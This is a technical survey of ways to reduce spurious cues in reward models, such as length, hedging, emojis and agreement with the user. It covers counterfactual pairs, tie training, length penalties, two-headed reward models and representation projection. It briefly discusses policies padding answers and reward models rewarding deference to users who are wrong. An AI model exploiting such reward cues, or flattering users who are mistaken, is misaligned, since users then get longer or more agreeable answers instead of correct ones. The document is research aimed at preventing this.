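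In RM-Bench's "hard" setting, the wrong answer has the more attractive style, as in cue-conflicting pairs. PRISM was right 46.9% of the time in this setting, below the 50% expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks PRISM's penalties, scored 46.6%, and the best model in the comparison scored 53.0%. PRISM had the highest overall average, at 71.0%, because it did better on the easier settings. The models were trained on different data, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the method, but PRISM's near-zero correlations did not make it reliable when style and correctness conflicted.

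CausalRM improved accuracy on unaltered preference pairs by about 2 to 3 points over a standard reward model, on familiar datasets and on new ones. In maths, its average score hardly changed with the length of the chosen solutions, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. But this comparison was across different problems, and harder problems often need longer solutions. The other models may therefore have given lower scores because the solutions were long or because the problems were hard.

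The policies trained with these reward models differed more than the reward models' accuracy would suggest. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the network's representation without splitting it, ranked 82.5% of the pairs correctly on new maths datasets, against 83.0% for the standard model. But the policy trained with InfoRM solved only 49.9% of the problems, down from 80.0% before reinforcement learning. The policy trained with CausalRM solved 89.6%. Most of that improvement did not require separating causal from non-causal features, because the policy trained with GoalRM solved 88.5%. GoalRM instead trains the network to distinguish preferred from rejected responses more clearly.

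## Does training on pairs that differ only in the cue help?

Training on these pairs helps when the two answers in each pair are equally good. Researchers could arrange this in experiments with artificial cues, and adding such pairs made models much more accurate on data where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. With ordinary answers, someone has to judge whether the two are equally good, and mistakes can preserve the bias or weaken the reward for quality.

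### Building the pairs

Data augmentation adds new pairs in which the cue does not predict the label, whereas reweighting and penalties use the pairs that people have already judged. Suppose a language model pads an answer about exercise without adding information. A developer can label the original as the winner or the two versions as a tie. Labelling the original as the winner has a stronger effect against padding, but it continues to lower the padded version's relative score after the preference for padding has gone, so too many of these pairs can teach the reward model to penalise length. A tie has no further effect once the reward model gives both versions the same score.

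Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on counterfactual pairs designed to correct the biases they had measured. Average miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the majority of raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and the raters' fell by 10.6 percentage points.

The RRM method (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares answers across prompts without rewriting them, so that an answer to the question can win against an off-topic one whatever its length. It also adds neutral pairs, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes as two answers written for other prompts and labelled a tie for the current prompt. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses counterfactual pairs to counter length bias. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, both methods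 keep many of the added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines pairs that have a winner with ties:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, while trying to change little else. The better version is the winner.
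3. Crome attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels each pair as a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which a reward model trained on the original data was uncertain or wrong.

If the rewriting makes an answer about insurance disputes more complete and therefore longer, length and completeness both predict the winner, so the pair cannot separate them. When the same two versions are paired with a question about the boiling point of water, neither is useful, but one is still longer. Training on this pair as a tie teaches the reward model that length alone earns nothing. Researchers don't have to identify length as a cue, because the tie also penalises reliance on any other irrelevant difference between the versions.

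Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in the safety category and 7.2% in reasoning. It also improved best-of-N selection on RewardBench, GSM8K (maths problems) and WildGuardTest (safety), and the gains held as N increased. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the ties contributed.

Ties on unrelated questions have two weaknesses. A flexible network could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers but still reward it in relevant ones. Off-topic answers are also not always equally bad. A polite refusal to explain how to make a weapon is better than an explanation, whatever the question was. RRM's neutral pairs have the same problem, and *Selective Tie Learning* notes that its theory of ties does not cover them because the two answers generally differ in core content.

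### Why a tie penalises only the cue

Let m be the difference between the scores of two equally good answers. If each answer is the winner half of the time, the average loss is

tie loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 and 1.13 when m is 2. It depends only on the size of the gap m, so it is the same whichever answer scores higher.

The minimum is at zero because training corrects a wrong prediction more strongly than it reinforces a right one. With a lead of 1 point, the model gives the leading answer a 73% chance of winning. Training then widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 if the leading answer is labelled the winner, and narrows it with a strength of 0.73 if the other answer is. Over many ties, the narrowing outweighs the widening until the two scores are equal.

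Now suppose the score is a weighted sum of core features and cues. The gap is then

m = core weights · core differences + cue weights · cue differences.

When two responses have equal core features, the core weights don't affect the gap m between their scores, so only a change in the cue weights can lower the loss. For small m, the loss on a tie is about 0.69 + m²/8, so the tie acts like a penalty on the square of the cue's contribution to the score.

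Moya and colleagues put ties into the ordinary DPO loss by choosing the winner of each tie at random. RRM and Crome instead use a target probability of one half, which gives the same loss on average. Always naming the same version as the winner would create a new bias.

### How much do ties reduce a cue's weight?

The main theorem of Moya and colleagues compares the weights that a model would learn from unlimited data with and without ties. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. The random labels mean that ties add nothing to μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. They do add variation in the cues. The settled weights now satisfy

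[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ̃ = (2α/β) μ,

where Σ_tie records how much the cues differ within ties and is zero for the core features.

The earlier example had one core feature and one cue, each with a variance of 1. Their covariance was 0.5, and β was 1. Suppose ties make up 30% of the data, and the cue has a variance of 5 within them.

| Average cue difference in ordinary pairs | Core weight, no ties | Core weight, with ties | Cue weight, no ties | Cue weight, with ties |
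|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.087 | −0.053 | −0.014 |

Ties shrink the cue weight whether the model rewards or penalises the cue, and they do not change a weight of zero. The core weight moves towards 0.080, the value it would have if the model had no access to the cue. In simulations with five core features and five cues, Moya and colleagues also found that ties moved the core weights much closer to the values learned without the cues.

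If the cues are uncorrelated with each other and vary equally, the theorem gives an upper limit on how much of their weight remains:

remaining share ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²),

where λ is the variance of each cue in ordinary pairs and σ² its variance in ties. With 30% ties, λ = 1 and σ² = 5, the limit is 32%. The proof also assumes that the ties do not strengthen whatever drives the cue weights in the first place.

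The theorem limits the combined effect of all the cues, but a single cue can still gain weight. Suppose raters reward length with a weight of 0.100 and ignore lists, but answers with lists tend to be longer (correlation 0.5). If the ties above vary only in length, the weight on length falls to 0.026 while the weight on lists rises from 0 to 0.037. Lists gain weight because they partly predict the preference for length that the smaller length weight no longer captures. Ties that vary in both cues would reduce this effect.

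### Results with artificial cues

In linear simulations, the reduction in cue weights closely matched the formula. The results for neural networks are less exact but also show less reliance on the cue. In the experiment where accuracy on pairs with a reversed cue stayed at about 25% despite more data, it rose to about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties between versions of the same item with the spurious features reversed. The ties made little difference when the training set was small and helped more as it grew. The network still used the cue, since its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher on pairs where the cue agreed with quality than on pairs where it did not.

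Moya and colleagues also added ties, or pairs of hotels of almost equal value, to the hotel experiment. In one version, one hotel in each tie had the most attractive irrelevant details, such as a new building and a large lobby, and the other had the least attractive. In a second version, those details differed little. Ties made up 30% of the data in both versions.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
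|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both versions added the same number of pairs, so the 10-point difference between them on the reversed test comes from the kind of tie. In a separate series of runs, each additional tie helped less as more were added. Accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%.

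A simple reduction in the cue's weight does not fully explain these results. A model that still slightly favoured attractive details should do worst when the correlation is reversed, but with high-contrast ties the model did worse when there was no correlation. If it had come to dislike those details, it would do well on the reversed test, but it should also have done worst on familiar data. The test sets themselves may explain some of the difference.

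These language models chose between two given hotels. Only a simulation with five possible answers tested what happens when a policy maximizes reward, and ties also reduced the loss of performance there. We therefore don't know whether a reward model trained on ties would stop a policy from padding its answers.

### Which ties are worth using?

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. For a linear model, *Selective Tie Learning* shows that a tie changes the cue weights along

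(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d,

where d is the difference in cues and tanh(m/2) is the probability the model gives to the leading answer minus the probability it gives to the other. At m = 0 this is zero, however different the two answers look. A tie between a padded and a concise answer is therefore wasted on a model that is already indifferent to padding.

The paper's less compute-intensive selection rule follows from this. One trains a model on the ordinary pairs, uses it to score every candidate tie, keeps the ties with the largest score gaps, and then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. If the cue differences in the candidates follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is its score gap. Under that assumption, a tie with a gap of 2 points has about 12 times the expected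 benefit of one with a gap of half a point.

A more exact rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's total reliance on cues. It can identify ties that would increase that reliance, for instance by changing the weights of correlated cues. In the linear experiment, it correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. But using it means estimating how the whole model would respond to each tie, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. Choosing ties by the size of the gap did about as well in most of the experiments, and better in one.

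The emoji experiment used real answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and the researchers usually inserted more blue-diamond emojis into it than into the unsafe one. Each tie paired the safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. The paper's hotel experiment also used exact ties, made by copying one hotel's irrelevant details into another hotel's profile. The table compares accuracy under the two ways of choosing ties when the cue was reversed.

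| Experiment | Ties chosen by gap | Random ties with similar or lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties chosen by the rule, the hotel model reached 92.1%, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. For emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Choosing ties by the rule also helped when the cue carried no information, so the models had not simply learned to prefer answers with less of the cue. These runs used a 1-billion-parameter language model. A single run with a 4-billion-parameter model gave similar but less even gains.

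Adding ties worked better when the researchers restarted training from the original model than when they continued training the model that had already learned the cue. With all 2,000 hotel ties, accuracy on reversed pairs reached 95.3% after a restart and 80.2% after continued training. The typical gap between the scores of equally good hotels was 5.2 points before any ties, 5.7 after continued training and 0.7 after a restart. Continued training may have improved accuracy by strengthening the useful features without weakening the cue. This is a problem for developers who hope to repair a finished model without starting over.

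The selection rule can also favor false ties, a risk that doesn't arise when every tie is exact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate ties are false because the rewriting damaged the content. A good reward model will score the damaged responses lower, which gives those pairs large gaps, so the rule may pick them first. If it selected 300 ties and took all 100 false ones, the share of false ties would rise from a tenth to a third. Training on them would teach the model to ignore damage it had correctly penalized. One remedy is to check only the selected ties by hand, 300 pairs instead of 1,000.

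### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot observe true quality and have to estimate it from noisy judgements. Small errors do limited harm if they are unrelated to the cue. In the worked example with an average cue difference of 0.03, exact ties gave a core weight of 0.077. If the core feature also varies within ties, with a variance of 0.1, that weight falls to 0.073. If it varies as much as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls to 0.052, because the random labels then train the model to ignore real differences in quality. It is not yet known how much error tie training can tolerate in practice.

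A rewriting model can introduce such errors. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, it added new advice to the padded answer about exercise. A rewriting model also has its own style. This does no harm in ties, because the rewritten answer wins half of the time and training reduces the reward for that style along with the cue. But if the rewritten version always loses, the reward model can learn to penalise the rewriter's style. Crome partly avoids this by creating both improved versions that win and damaged versions that lose, though the two need to be about equally common after filtering.

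Human raters make a more serious error, because a cue can hide a difference in quality. Suppose raters value one unit of confidence as much as half a unit of accuracy. They will judge two answers equal when one is half a unit less accurate but one unit more confident. A reward model with the same bias gives both answers the same score, so the tie loss is already at its minimum and the bias stays. If the model valued confidence less than the raters do, training on this tie would raise its weight on confidence and lower its weight on accuracy. Training on ties that biased raters choose by overall impression can therefore remove a reward model's preference for a cue beyond the raters' own, but it preserves the preference they share.

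Labels from careful raters can still correct for the mistakes of hasty ones. Suppose most labels come from raters who read quickly, while the ties come from specialists with time to check sources. A well-presented mistake may fool both groups, but the specialists will also find pairs of equally accurate answers where a quick reader would choose the more confident one. Training on those ties reduces the weight the reward model puts on confidence. This can bring the model closer to the specialists' judgement, but not beyond it. The specialists may not need to label much of the data, since ties produced half of the improvement in the hotel experiment when they made up only a tenth of the data.

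### Ties compared with group labels

Balancing and group DRO require less judgement than ties, but someone has to name the cue.

| Method | Does someone have to name the cue? | Does someone have to judge that quality is equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or group DRO | Yes | No |
| Ties made by editing a cue | Yes | Yes |
| Ties marked by raters | No | Yes |
| Ties on an unrelated question | No | No, the method assumes it |

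The extra judgement helps show whether people chose longer answers for their length or for their content, which group labels don't reveal. For example, a tie between a wordy and a concise version of the same insurance advice teaches the reward model that extra words add nothing, without penalising a longer answer that includes another necessary step.

This works only if the reward model can distinguish an extra step from extra words. If it can't, length may be its best indicator of completeness, and training on ties will stop it from using length. In the emoji experiment, a simpler case, adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on pairs like the original training data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the emojis had helped the model identify the safe answer.

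The easiest source of ties may be comparisons that users have already left undecided. In Scale AI's data, about 13% of comparisons between answers that differed by 2,000 tokens had no winner. Some of those users probably found the answers equally good or equally bad, while others may not have read the extra 2,000 tokens closely enough to know. The experiments described here did not use such ties.

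## Can a cue be removed from the reward score itself?

A developer can often remove part of a reward model's preference for a cue by correcting the score, without collecting new human choices. This works best when the unwanted part of the preference is the same on every prompt, such as a fixed penalty for hedging. It fails for agreement with the user, because the correction removes the reward for agreeing with users who are right as well as for deferring to users who are wrong. The methods differ in how much the developer must specify about the cue. A length penalty requires a measure of length and a choice of how large the penalty should be, while the probe method requires only examples of answers with more and less of the cue.

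### Length penalties

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for each character or token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length(y).

Because reward models use different scales, a length penalty that suits one can be useless or harmful for another. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) subtracted 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered the score by 1 point. DeBERTa's average gap between chosen and rejected answers is 0.005 points, which five extra characters would cancel. When they used eight reward models to rank language models, the penalty made one ranking worse and did not improve another.

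One can calculate the price instead of guessing it. In a given set of answers, the value that removes the linear correlation between score and length is

α = Cov(r, length) / Var(length).

During reinforcement learning, however, the policy's answers change, and the right price changes with them.

Even a well-chosen length penalty does not depend on the prompt. Suppose a reward model scores a complete 2,000-character answer about an insurance dispute 1.5 points above a 400-character answer that leaves out the deadlines. A penalty of 0.001 points per character subtracts 1.6 points more from the complete answer, which then scores 0.1 points below the shorter one.

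### Separate heads for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let training find the price. Their reward model has two final layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices through the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and training also lowers

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

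where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. The length head can then absorb the raters' preference for long answers, and developers discard it before training a policy.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for a standard reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality head. Overall accuracy was 70.1% for the standard model and 69.2% for the quality head. The quality head was more accurate on pairs in which people chose the shorter answer (45.4%, compared with 39.3% for the standard model) and less accurate on the other pairs (82.4%, compared with 86.8%).

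Those figures imply that the quality head still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model and 66% for the raters. The near-zero correlation pools answers to different prompts, so the head could still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Noisy labels could also explain the 73% figure. By the baseline calculation used earlier for worst-group accuracy, a judge that ignored length would pick the longer answer in about 74% of pairs if raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, but in only 64% if they agreed 72.6% of the time.

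Chen and colleagues also compared policies whose answers had similar lengths. GPT-4 rated the policies trained with ODIN above those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were also trained with a length penalty and a cap on extreme rewards. Eight students who compared the answers also preferred those from the ODIN policies.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

A fixed price assumes that each extra character earns the same undeserved reward. Huang and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the score as the sum of two parts:

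r(x, y) = true reward + b(length).

The method estimates the curve b from a collection of answers that the reward model has already scored. At each length, it fits a short straight line through the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to the answers closest in length and less to outliers. It then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. The curve can be steep for short answers and flat for long ones. Fitting it to 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

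The method makes the strong assumption that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. Where longer answers tend to be more complete, the curve includes some of their real advantage, and subtracting the curve removes that too.

Fitting one curve to all prompts can also penalise longer answers that the reward model had not favoured. In the earlier example, insurance answers were on average 380 words longer than answers about boiling points and scored 2 points higher. A line through those averages rises by about half a point per 100 words. Subtracting it would take about half a point from an insurance answer that was 100 words longer than an equally good rival. This may be why the correction left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B preferring the shorter of two answers to the same prompt.

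Across 33 reward models, combining the curve with a length penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about 1 point. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the benchmark's own answers, though without using the labels, so a curve fitted to other data might do less well. The method also works for other cues that a program can count. A curve for headers, lists and bold text raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

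They then trained a Llama model with DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model, and measured its win rate after adjusting for length. The win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the simple penalty and 50.5% with the curve, so the simple penalty produced most of the gain. If length is partly informative, a developer can subtract only a fraction of the curve, but has to choose that fraction.

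### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct the network's internal representation instead, so they don't need a formula that relates the cue to the reward. The correction to this representation, also called the hidden state h, has four steps:

1. Collect answers with more and less of the cue. For length, these were padded and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems.
2. Average the hidden states of each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which the researchers call a probe.
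3. For each new answer, replace h with h − α(p · h)p. At α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p.
4. Calculate the score from the new hidden state.

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the corrected score is

w · h − α(p · h)(w · p),

which is the score one would get by changing the weights to w − α(w · p)p. Last-layer retraining refits all of these weights on preference pairs balanced by group, whereas the projection changes them along one direction and needs no preference labels.

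Suppose h has only two components, quality and wordiness, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If the padded and concise examples differ only in wordiness, then p = (0, 1), and the corrected weights are 1 and 0. But if the padded examples also tend to be better, p might be (0.6, 0.8). The weights then become 0.4 and −0.3, so the reward model gives quality less than half its original weight and penalises wordiness. The padded and concise examples therefore need to match in quality, just as ties do.

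The projection removes a preference for the cue or a penalty on it, whichever the model has. In the table, the padding columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy when the correct maths solution is padded. The hedging columns give the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Padding, before | Padding, after | Hedging, before | Hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
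| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The hedging result is the more impressive one because the remaining preference for direct answers depends on whether the model can answer the question. The fixed penalty on hedging had hidden this useful signal. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on nearly all MMLU questions, whether or not it could answer them. Afterwards, it did so on 65.4% of the questions whose answers it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those whose answers it ranked incorrectly.

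The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction. Among the newer models, the AllenAI model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9% with the length correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly, but their test only rules out a loss as large as 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models in the public ranking.

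The best-of-N test on AlpacaEval used new length probes, built from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjusting for length, the answers selected by four of the five corrected models won slightly more than half of their comparisons with the original selections. The AllenAI model's selections won only 46.2%. That model originally had only a slight preference for short answers, and naturally long and short answers also differ in content, so its probe may have removed some information about quality.

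On GSM8K, the length correction raised average best-of-N accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models averaged about 69.4% both before and after the correction, which had little effect because their scores hardly varied with length on these problems.

### How much should the projection remove?

A stronger projection doesn't always improve calibration. Fein and colleagues also built probes for stated confidence, using answers labelled "low", "medium" or "high", and varied the projection strength α. The table shows the rank correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and whether the model could answer the question, so higher values mean better calibration.

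| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection more than doubled calibration for Skywork-Qwen-8B but more than halved it for the two Llama-based models. Those two were the best calibrated before projection, so their response to the labels probably contained more real information about whether an answer was right. At α = 1.5, the projection leaves a component half the original size in the opposite direction, and the four newer models had almost no calibration left. Choosing α therefore requires questions with known answers, even though building the probe doesn't require preference labels.

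### Why the correction fails for agreement

Fein and colleagues built an agreement probe from answers that accepted a user's suggestion and answers that rejected it. They measured deference to wrong suggestions on questions that the reward model could answer alone, and the benefit of right suggestions on questions that it could not. These four cases show the range of results:

| Reward model and benchmark | Follows a wrong user, before | After | Follows a right user, before | After |
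|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, maths | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, MMLU | 23.9% | 22.3% | 43.4% | 38.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BIG-bench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |

The probe separates agreement from disagreement but does not detect whether the user is right, so a single projection removes the reward for agreement in either case. Suppose agreement adds 2 points to an answer's score. Removing those points helps when the user is wrong. But when the user is right and the reward model cannot work out the answer, they may be the only reason the right answer scores highest.

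Some of that loss would be acceptable if the reward model ignored the user's suggestions entirely, since it would lose the benefit of right suggestions but never be misled by wrong ones. The projection did not make the model ignore suggestions either. On maths, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often than before, so either the suggestion also affects its scores through other directions or the projection removed information about correctness.

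To keep useful agreement and remove the rest, a linear correction would need a direction that separates the two. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the hidden states of five models. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00 for separating padded from concise answers and between 0.81 and 1.00 for hedged from direct ones, but only between 0.49 and 0.77 for agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest AUC for agreement and was also the least inclined to follow a wrong user, though with only five models this could be a coincidence.

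Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and answer order "low-complexity" biases, and agreement and familiar style "high-complexity" ones. The classifier's results support the contrast between hedging and agreement, but they only loosely predict how well a correction works. For answer order, the AUC was only 0.65 for DeBERTa, yet the correction reduced the variation in its maths accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had an AUC of 0.89, but its variation fell only from 17.2 points to 16.0.

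Knowing which cue a reward model favors is therefore not enough to tell whether a simple correction can remove it. The unwanted preference has to be roughly constant across prompts, and the network has to represent it separately from the information worth keeping. Stated confidence met both conditions much better in Skywork-Qwen-8B than in Skywork-Llama-8B. Length can meet them when it comes from padding, but not when the answer needs an extra step, because the right length then depends on the prompt.

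### Do sparse reward models separate the cues better?

If a cue shares a direction with useful information, a different representation might separate them. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as a sum of many factors, and their method doesn't require anyone to name a cue. Each factor contributes its strength in the answer multiplied by a weight that is the same for all answers. Neither number can be negative, and training pushes most of these numbers towards zero.

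On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model and 0.12 for the sparse one. A good reward model should tend to score the longer answers lower on these pairs, because they are wrong. The published averages imply that the sparse model was right on about 36% of the pairs, compared with 33.6% for the standard model, so both still usually preferred the wrong answer. Sparsity discards factors that do little to predict people's choices, so it may keep length, which often predicts them well.

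*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a sparse autoencoder on its hidden states. This second network rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. A small linear layer learns from these features how much to add to each score. The researchers tested the method on answer pairs that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly before the text was altered and incorrectly afterward. In one test, they appended a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. In another, they reworded both answers until the ranking flipped.

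On pairs from HH-RLHF, the correction restored the right order in 81.3% of cases with appended phrases but only 20.5% of cases with rewording. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it did so in 92.3% and 51.7% of cases, respectively. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of the original. As with the planted phrases used to test training methods, a fixed string was easier to correct for than a change spread across the answer. The appended phrases are an imperfect test of bias, since a false warning arguably makes an answer worse.

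The most promising result is that sparse features can reveal differences that are hard to find in ordinary hidden states. A classifier that used hidden states could barely tell reworded HH-RLHF pairs from the originals, with 50.9% accuracy, but one that used sparse features reached 94.6%. Neither paper tested whether sparse features also separate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong.
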